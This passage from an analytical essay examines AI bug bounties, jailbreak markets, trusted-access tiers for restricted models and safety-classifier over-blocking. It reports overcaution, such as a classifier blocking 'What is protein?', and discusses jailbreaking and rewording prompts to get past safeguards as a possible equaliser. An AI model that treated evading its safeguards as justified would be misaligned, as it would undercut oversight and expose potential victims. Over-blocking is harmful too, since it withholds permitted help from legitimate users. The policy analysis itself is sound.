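A bounty that leads to a repair takes power from everyone who held the exploit and makes the model's users safer. Bounties also spread money and skill. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* says that 562 people in 64 countries earned rewards from Microsoft in the latest year, up from 344 the year before, while the average per person fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. These figures cover all of Microsoft's products, and most of the flaws may have had nothing to do with AI.

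Gray Swan's new platform trains beginners with practice challenges and gives them certificates. The best performers can get invitations to paid testing. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. Training people to attack AI systems carries a small risk, but otherwise only providers and criminals would have the skill.

The provider, by contrast, gains the knowledge and makes the decisions. OpenAI sets the Bio Bounty's challenge, decides how much to pay for a partial success, and chooses who may enter. The Melbourne lawyer might not have looked promising on a form that asked for affiliation and experience. Anthropic alone decides whether a reported vulnerability exists and whether the finder acted in good faith, and it acquires full rights to use the report. It also bars people who live in countries under American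 sanctions.

A person who reports a flaw to Anthropic's bug bounty program has very little bargaining power. Anthropic won't pay for a report unless it contains enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and the finder may not demand payment as a condition of submitting the report. Once Anthropic has the report, it has what it needs, and the finder has to rely on it to decide fairly. Gray Swan's earlier contest was less one-sided because automatic graders applied the same rules to everyone.

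Providers also decide what people look for by choosing what to pay for. A researcher who needs an income will study software flaws before hidden biases in a hiring model, because only the software flaws earn money. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products over about two years. That is useful income for researchers, but it is less than half of what one victim of stolen access owed.

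When an anonymous exploit holder discloses the exploit to the provider, this usually reduces private power, because customers and courts can find the provider. The reduction is smaller if their agreement stops outsiders from learning what the provider knew and how long it took to act.

### The case for closed programmes

Several of these limits have good reasons. A public hunt for biological jailbreaks would invite thousands of strangers to try to get help with weapons, and a successful entry might contain the help that the safeguard is meant to prevent. Vetting keeps that material among fewer people. It also helps the provider tell testers from criminals, since their requests may look identical. For the same reason, Gray Swan lets the public attack only models with their safeguards on. It sometimes uses models without safeguards in private contests, where it vets the participants and they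 sign non-disclosure agreements.

Narrow scopes limit how much companies spend on bounties. 0DIN had 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, and paying even $1,000 for each would have cost $130,000. Anthropic pays one bounty for all software flaws that share a cause, but that rule would be hard to apply to jailbreaks because nobody can easily tell whether two differently worded prompts exploit the same weakness. OpenAI's requirement that an agent attack work half the time also makes reports easier to check, because an employee who tries such an attack ten times will almost certainly see it succeed.

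Providers also need some freedom to reject reports. Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written or scanner-generated reports of purely theoretical flaws. A company that had to pay for every plausible claim would soon receive more claims than its staff could read.

These arguments are strongest for biological weapons and for keeping a working attack secret until it is fixed. They are much weaker as a reason to let the provider alone decide what it owes, since it saves money whenever it rejects a claim. A provider that treated finders badly would normally get a bad name and fewer reports, but finders can't warn each other if their non-disclosure agreement covers the dispute. An outside tester, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could confirm whether a disputed exploit works without publishing anything. This would give the finder an alternative to the buyers who pay $60 a month.

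## Equal access to restricted AI capabilities

Most people blocked by a safeguard have no exploit to use or sell. They are students, biologists and security researchers whose harmless questions a classifier flags as dangerous, while selected organisations have permission to get the same answers. Whether this is unfair depends on what people should have equally.

- **Equal capability** means that everyone can get the same help from a model.
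- **Equal treatment** means that a system that makes decisions about people judges them all by the same standard, so nobody gains by knowing a trick.
- **Equal protection** means that people are equally safe from manipulated systems and from anyone who would use a model to attack them.

Improving one of these can worsen another. Suppose a charity learns that a hiring model favours a certain phrase and teaches it to half of the applicants from a poor district. The ability to game the model is now more evenly spread, but the district's other applicants face stiffer competition. If a provider blocks all questions about breaking into computers, attackers get less help, but so does a volunteer who checks a small clinic's software. A large hospital with a security department may then end up much safer than the clinic.

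### How a safety margin creates tiers

Anthropic offers Mythos, the less restricted version of its strongest model, only to vetted users and offers Fable to the public. Giving vetted users capabilities that a provider blocks for everyone else is called trusted access.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorted the possible uses of Fable 5 into four categories in July 2026.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
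|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounty work | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, security training | Allow |

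A block can therefore be wrong in two ways. If Fable 5 refuses to debug a harmless program, the classifier has made a mistake, and better training could correct it. If it refuses to help a penetration tester, who breaks into a client's system with the client's permission, the classifier has worked as intended, although the tester has done nothing wrong. An attacker could send exactly the same request. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and who authorised it, and a classifier can't reliably tell that from the text.

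Blocking bug bounty work is especially awkward because people who look for flaws in order to report them help protect everyone. Anthropic set Fable 5 to block this work and only partly relaxed the rule in the next version, Fable 5.1.

The safeguards also slightly reduce what the public can do in other kinds of work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks for agents. Weaker models took over whenever Fable's safeguards intervened, so some of the interrupted tasks may still have succeeded. The gap was much smaller between the next two versions on a set of scientific research tasks, for which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable.

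### How often safeguards stop harmless requests

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that even the question "What is protein?" sent the user to a weaker model. The question soon got a normal answer, but the article said Fable's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

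Anthropic says it knew this would frustrate people. Its alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier, which would have made programmers and lawyers wait because of a problem with biology. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. According to Anthropic, the system then passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic also expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1.

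Both figures are relative reductions, so they don't show how much blocking remains. An 85% cut could take wrongful blocking from 20% of harmless questions to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%. The 60% reduction combines the effects of two changes, as Anthropic made the classifier more precise and decided at the same time to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws. The classifier still redirects requests for penetration testing and exploit writing.

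An average over all users can hide a heavy burden on a few. Suppose biologists send 1,000 of 100,000 requests, and a classifier blocks half of theirs and nobody else's. The overall block rate is only 0.5%, even though the rate for biologists is 50%.

Because malicious requests are rare, even a good classifier will mostly block innocent people. Suppose people send a million biology questions a month and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest would stop 99 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, or roughly 500 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Cutting the wrongful blocks by 85% would lower that to about 76. If each wrongful block wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, stopping one malicious question costs about $76 instead of $500. Either amount is worth spending to withhold an answer that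 would have helped someone build a weapon, but not one found in any textbook.

### Who qualifies for trusted access

Anthropic used to have two separate routes for security work. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program gave other vetted teams weaker models with fewer restrictions. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that security teams could apply for one of three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) lists the tiers as Defense, Red Team and Specialized.

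OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with an automated identity check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Both companies have separate arrangements for biology.

| Scheme | Who can ask | What the provider considers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Security teams | Professional qualification and authorised defensive work |
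| Anthropic, life sciences | Life science professionals | Professional research and development |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Individuals and organisations | Identity, risk, intended use and benefit to the wider security field |
| OpenAI, life sciences | Selected institutions that have a service agreement | Biosafety, security controls and intended use |

An independent security researcher has the clearest route to access at OpenAI. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and, since September 2026, log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which ties the account to a physical device. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted organisations and invites security teams to apply, so a person working alone may find it harder to qualify.

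Independent biologists have a harder time getting access. OpenAI tells applicants to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to contact their account representative, but people without an institutional contract don't have one. For months before Anthropic opened its life sciences programme to applications, even established academics had to use weaker models. In August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models.

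Small firms can apply for the cybersecurity schemes, but the criteria seem to favour larger ones. OpenAI considers the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a company with thousands of customers can show more easily than a consultant with six. SecurityWeek reported in August that Anthropic was extending Mythos access through Glasswing to organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. A village water company may not have the staff to meet those requirements.

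Access has also depended on nationality. Before the export controls, Anthropic had announced that it would extend Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. When Mythos 5 returned in the summer, only some American organisations regained access at first, and Mythos 5.1 was also released only to American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit foreign partners. A hospital in Kenya could therefore wait longer for access than an equally competent hospital in Ohio with the same need.

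Price is not the main obstacle. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million input tokens, less than the $10 Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1. But vetted users may have to give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the Cyber Verification Program as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days. A new system will let customers with enough infrastructure of their own store the data themselves, but it is of little use to the consultant.

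These schemes also give the providers power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now a source of competitive advantage, along with talent, data and infrastructure. If two firms bid to test a bank's defences and only one has access to Mythos, the provider may have decided who wins the contract. Figures on how many applicants each provider accepts, by country and size of firm, would show how often this happens.

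### Jailbreaking as an equaliser

Someone who has been left out might see a jailbreak as a way to restore equality. The argument has four steps.

1. Safeguards block people with legitimate needs.
2. Trusted access helps only some of them.
3. A jailbreak gives the others the same capability without anyone's permission.
4. Jailbreaks therefore reduce an inequality that providers have created.

Steps 1 and 2 are true. Some critics also think the inequality harms everyone. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) called the concentration of these capabilities "net negative for humanity". Step 3 is much weaker.

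Few people without trusted access can jailbreak a well-defended model, because that ability is concentrated among specialists and persistent attackers. Suppose 1,000 small security firms fail to get trusted access and ten of them find a working jailbreak. Those ten catch up with the large firms, but the other 990 have ten more rivals with a better model. The new inequality is based on skill instead of size, which may be no fairer. A published jailbreak would help more of the small firms, but only until the provider blocked it.

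Bans also deter ordinary users more than criminals. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to limit, suspend or end a user's access if it merely suspects a violation. If a restricted answer is worth $500 to a consultant, and losing the account she uses for everyday work would cost her $5,000, she should not ask for it when the chance of a ban is above 10%. A criminal who rents a stolen account for $60 a month can ask even if a ban is certain, since he loses at most $60 and still gets the answer.

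The answer may not be worth $500 anyway, because some jailbreaks make a model much worse at hard questions. For security work, Anthropic's draft severity scale counts a jailbreak as a smaller gain for the attacker if the model produces many suggestions and only an expert can tell which ones work. The consultant would also gain less from such a model, and might do better with the weaker one that answers when Fable declines.

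She could also download an open-weight model and run it without breaking a provider's rules. The best open models trail closed ones by only about half a year on cyber tasks. An open model usually answers her questions without a jailbreak and with little risk of a ban, although she has to own or rent the hardware to run it. For work that can wait half a year, open models do more than jailbreaking to equalize access.

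The argument for equal access fits best where a classifier has made a mistake. A student who rewords "What is protein?" until the strong model answers takes nothing from anybody and gets an answer the provider would have wanted her to have. But attacking another person's agent doesn't equalise anything, however disadvantaged the attacker is, because it harms somebody who didn't create the disadvantage.

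### The people who would bear the harm

A defender of restrictions can accept that they are unequal but argue that equal capability is the wrong goal. If everyone could use Mythos to break into computers, the victims would mostly be people who had never asked for access to it. On Pettit's account of domination, each new user with that power is another stranger whose goodwill the potential victims depend on.

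There is already evidence of this risk. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* on misuse cases that Anthropic had published. Anthropic also cites the US intelligence agencies' view that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The company's own assessment is that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities he couldn't find elsewhere.

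The people caught misusing Claude were scientists. A laboratory post or a doctorate is most likely to help an applicant get access, but neither guarantees good intentions. OpenAI admits that its checks on organisations won't prevent all misuse, and it also relies on other safeguards.

Restrictions also harm people, though these victims are harder to identify. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks questions about toxins might delay the next such drug, and the patients who need it would have no more say than the victims of an attack. The reply is therefore strongest where a capability helps attackers much more than anyone else, as with ransomware, and weaker in drug research, where Anthropic expects AI to do the most good.

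### Giving defenders a head start

In cybersecurity, a middle course is to let defenders repair their systems before attackers get equally good tools. Suppose a hospital and a small clinic each have 20 flaws in their software. Without an advanced model, each finds and repairs 5. With one, the hospital repairs 15, but the clinic has only enough staff to repair 10. Attackers find a fifth of the remaining flaws without the model and four fifths with it. The table uses these invented numbers to show how many flaws attackers find.

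| Who has the model | Found at the hospital | Found at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Only the hospital | 1 | 3 |
| The hospital and the clinic | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone, including attackers | 4 | 8 |
| The hospital and attackers, but not the clinic | 4 | 12 |

Giving the model only to the hospital is unequal but harms nobody. Giving it to everyone, including attackers, makes capability equal but protection worse, especially for the clinic. This is a good argument for giving defenders access first, but it depends on keeping attackers from getting the same capability. If attackers get a similar model elsewhere while the clinic is still waiting for approval, the clinic is in the worst position in the table.

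People without access to restricted models may not have to wait long for similar capabilities. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* quotes the company as expecting many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Anthropic made that forecast before it launched Mythos 5 in June. Its own results also suggest that exclusive capabilities quickly become common. Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

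The head start is therefore useful only if defenders repair flaws during it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that its Glasswing partners had found many flaws but that cyber risk had not fallen enough. It now sends engineers to help operators of infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, and offers free, regular scans to open-source projects. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* had earlier promised grants for repairing live flaws in widely used projects.

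A scan lets people benefit from a model without having access to it. Anthropic's commercial product Claude Security similarly uses Mythos to search a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to check. In the example, the clinic would go from three flaws to two even if nobody approved it for Mythos. However, the provider would decide what to scan and how often, and the clinic would still need someone to install the repairs.

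### Remedies and whom they help

No single remedy improves all three kinds of equality, so it helps to ask who would notice a difference.

| Remedy | Who gains most | Who gains little |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower classifiers | Ordinary users with harmless questions | Professionals whose legitimate work looks like an attack |
| Appeals against blocks | Users who keep getting blocked by mistake | People with one urgent question |
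| Identity checks | Individuals without an institution behind them | People without accepted documents, or who need anonymity |
| Open application for trusted access | Small firms and foreign organisations | Anyone without time to apply |
| Human review of AI decisions | People who know that a system rejected them | People whom a cheat displaced without their knowledge |
| Public testing | Everyone whom a system judges | Anyone who profits from a secret quirk |

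Narrower classifiers should be the first step toward equal capability, because they take effect for everyone at once and nobody has to apply. The 85% reduction in biology probably did more for students and patients than any access scheme could, but narrower classifiers don't help penetration testers.

An **appeal** would let a user ask the provider to review a blocked request. Fable notifies users when it blocks a request, so they know when there is something to appeal. Most people will accept the weaker model's answer instead of waiting, so appeals may mainly benefit the provider by showing where its classifier makes mistakes. Attackers could learn the same thing by appealing, so a provider would have to limit how much it explained.

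**Identity checks** verify who an applicant is rather than whom they work for, which is fairer to independent researchers. They also make bans more effective, because a verified person can't simply open another account. This makes applicants accountable without requiring them to belong to a large institution. However, identity checks don't establish good intentions, and they would exclude a pseudonymous jailbreaker such as Pliny even if his purposes were harmless.

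Letting anyone apply for access is better than offering it by invitation only, but providers can still end up admitting only a narrow group. They could reserve some places for small organisations, give reasons for refusals and accept a reference from a national cybersecurity agency when they can't judge a foreign applicant themselves.

Human review supports equal treatment, but the time it takes limits how widely it can be used. At pymetrics, an average position would have had about 1,000 rejected applicants. Spending five minutes on each would take about 84 hours per position. If only a tenth of them asked for a review, it would take about eight hours, but those applicants would probably be more confident and better informed than the rest, which would create another inequality.

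Reviewing only rejections also misses manipulation almost completely. An applicant who got onto the shortlist by a trick won't complain, and the applicant who just missed the shortlist doesn't know why. A reviewer checking a random sample of accepted applications would have a better chance of finding the trick.

**Public testing** deals with the cause. Testers could send a hiring system pairs of applications that differ in one respect, as a recruitment agency can already do in private, and report any quirk to the employer and provider before publishing it. Nobody can exploit a quirk once it is repaired, so this remedy doesn't depend on applicants' skill, money or confidence.

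Similar tests can check the safeguards. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous study from June 2026, put harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 to measure how often its safety classifier blocked them in each subject. It warns that the provider can change the classifier at any time without changing the model, so a single test only shows how the classifier behaved that day. Repeating a test every month with the same questions would give biologists and security researchers an independent record of how often the public model's classifier blocks harmless questions in their fields.
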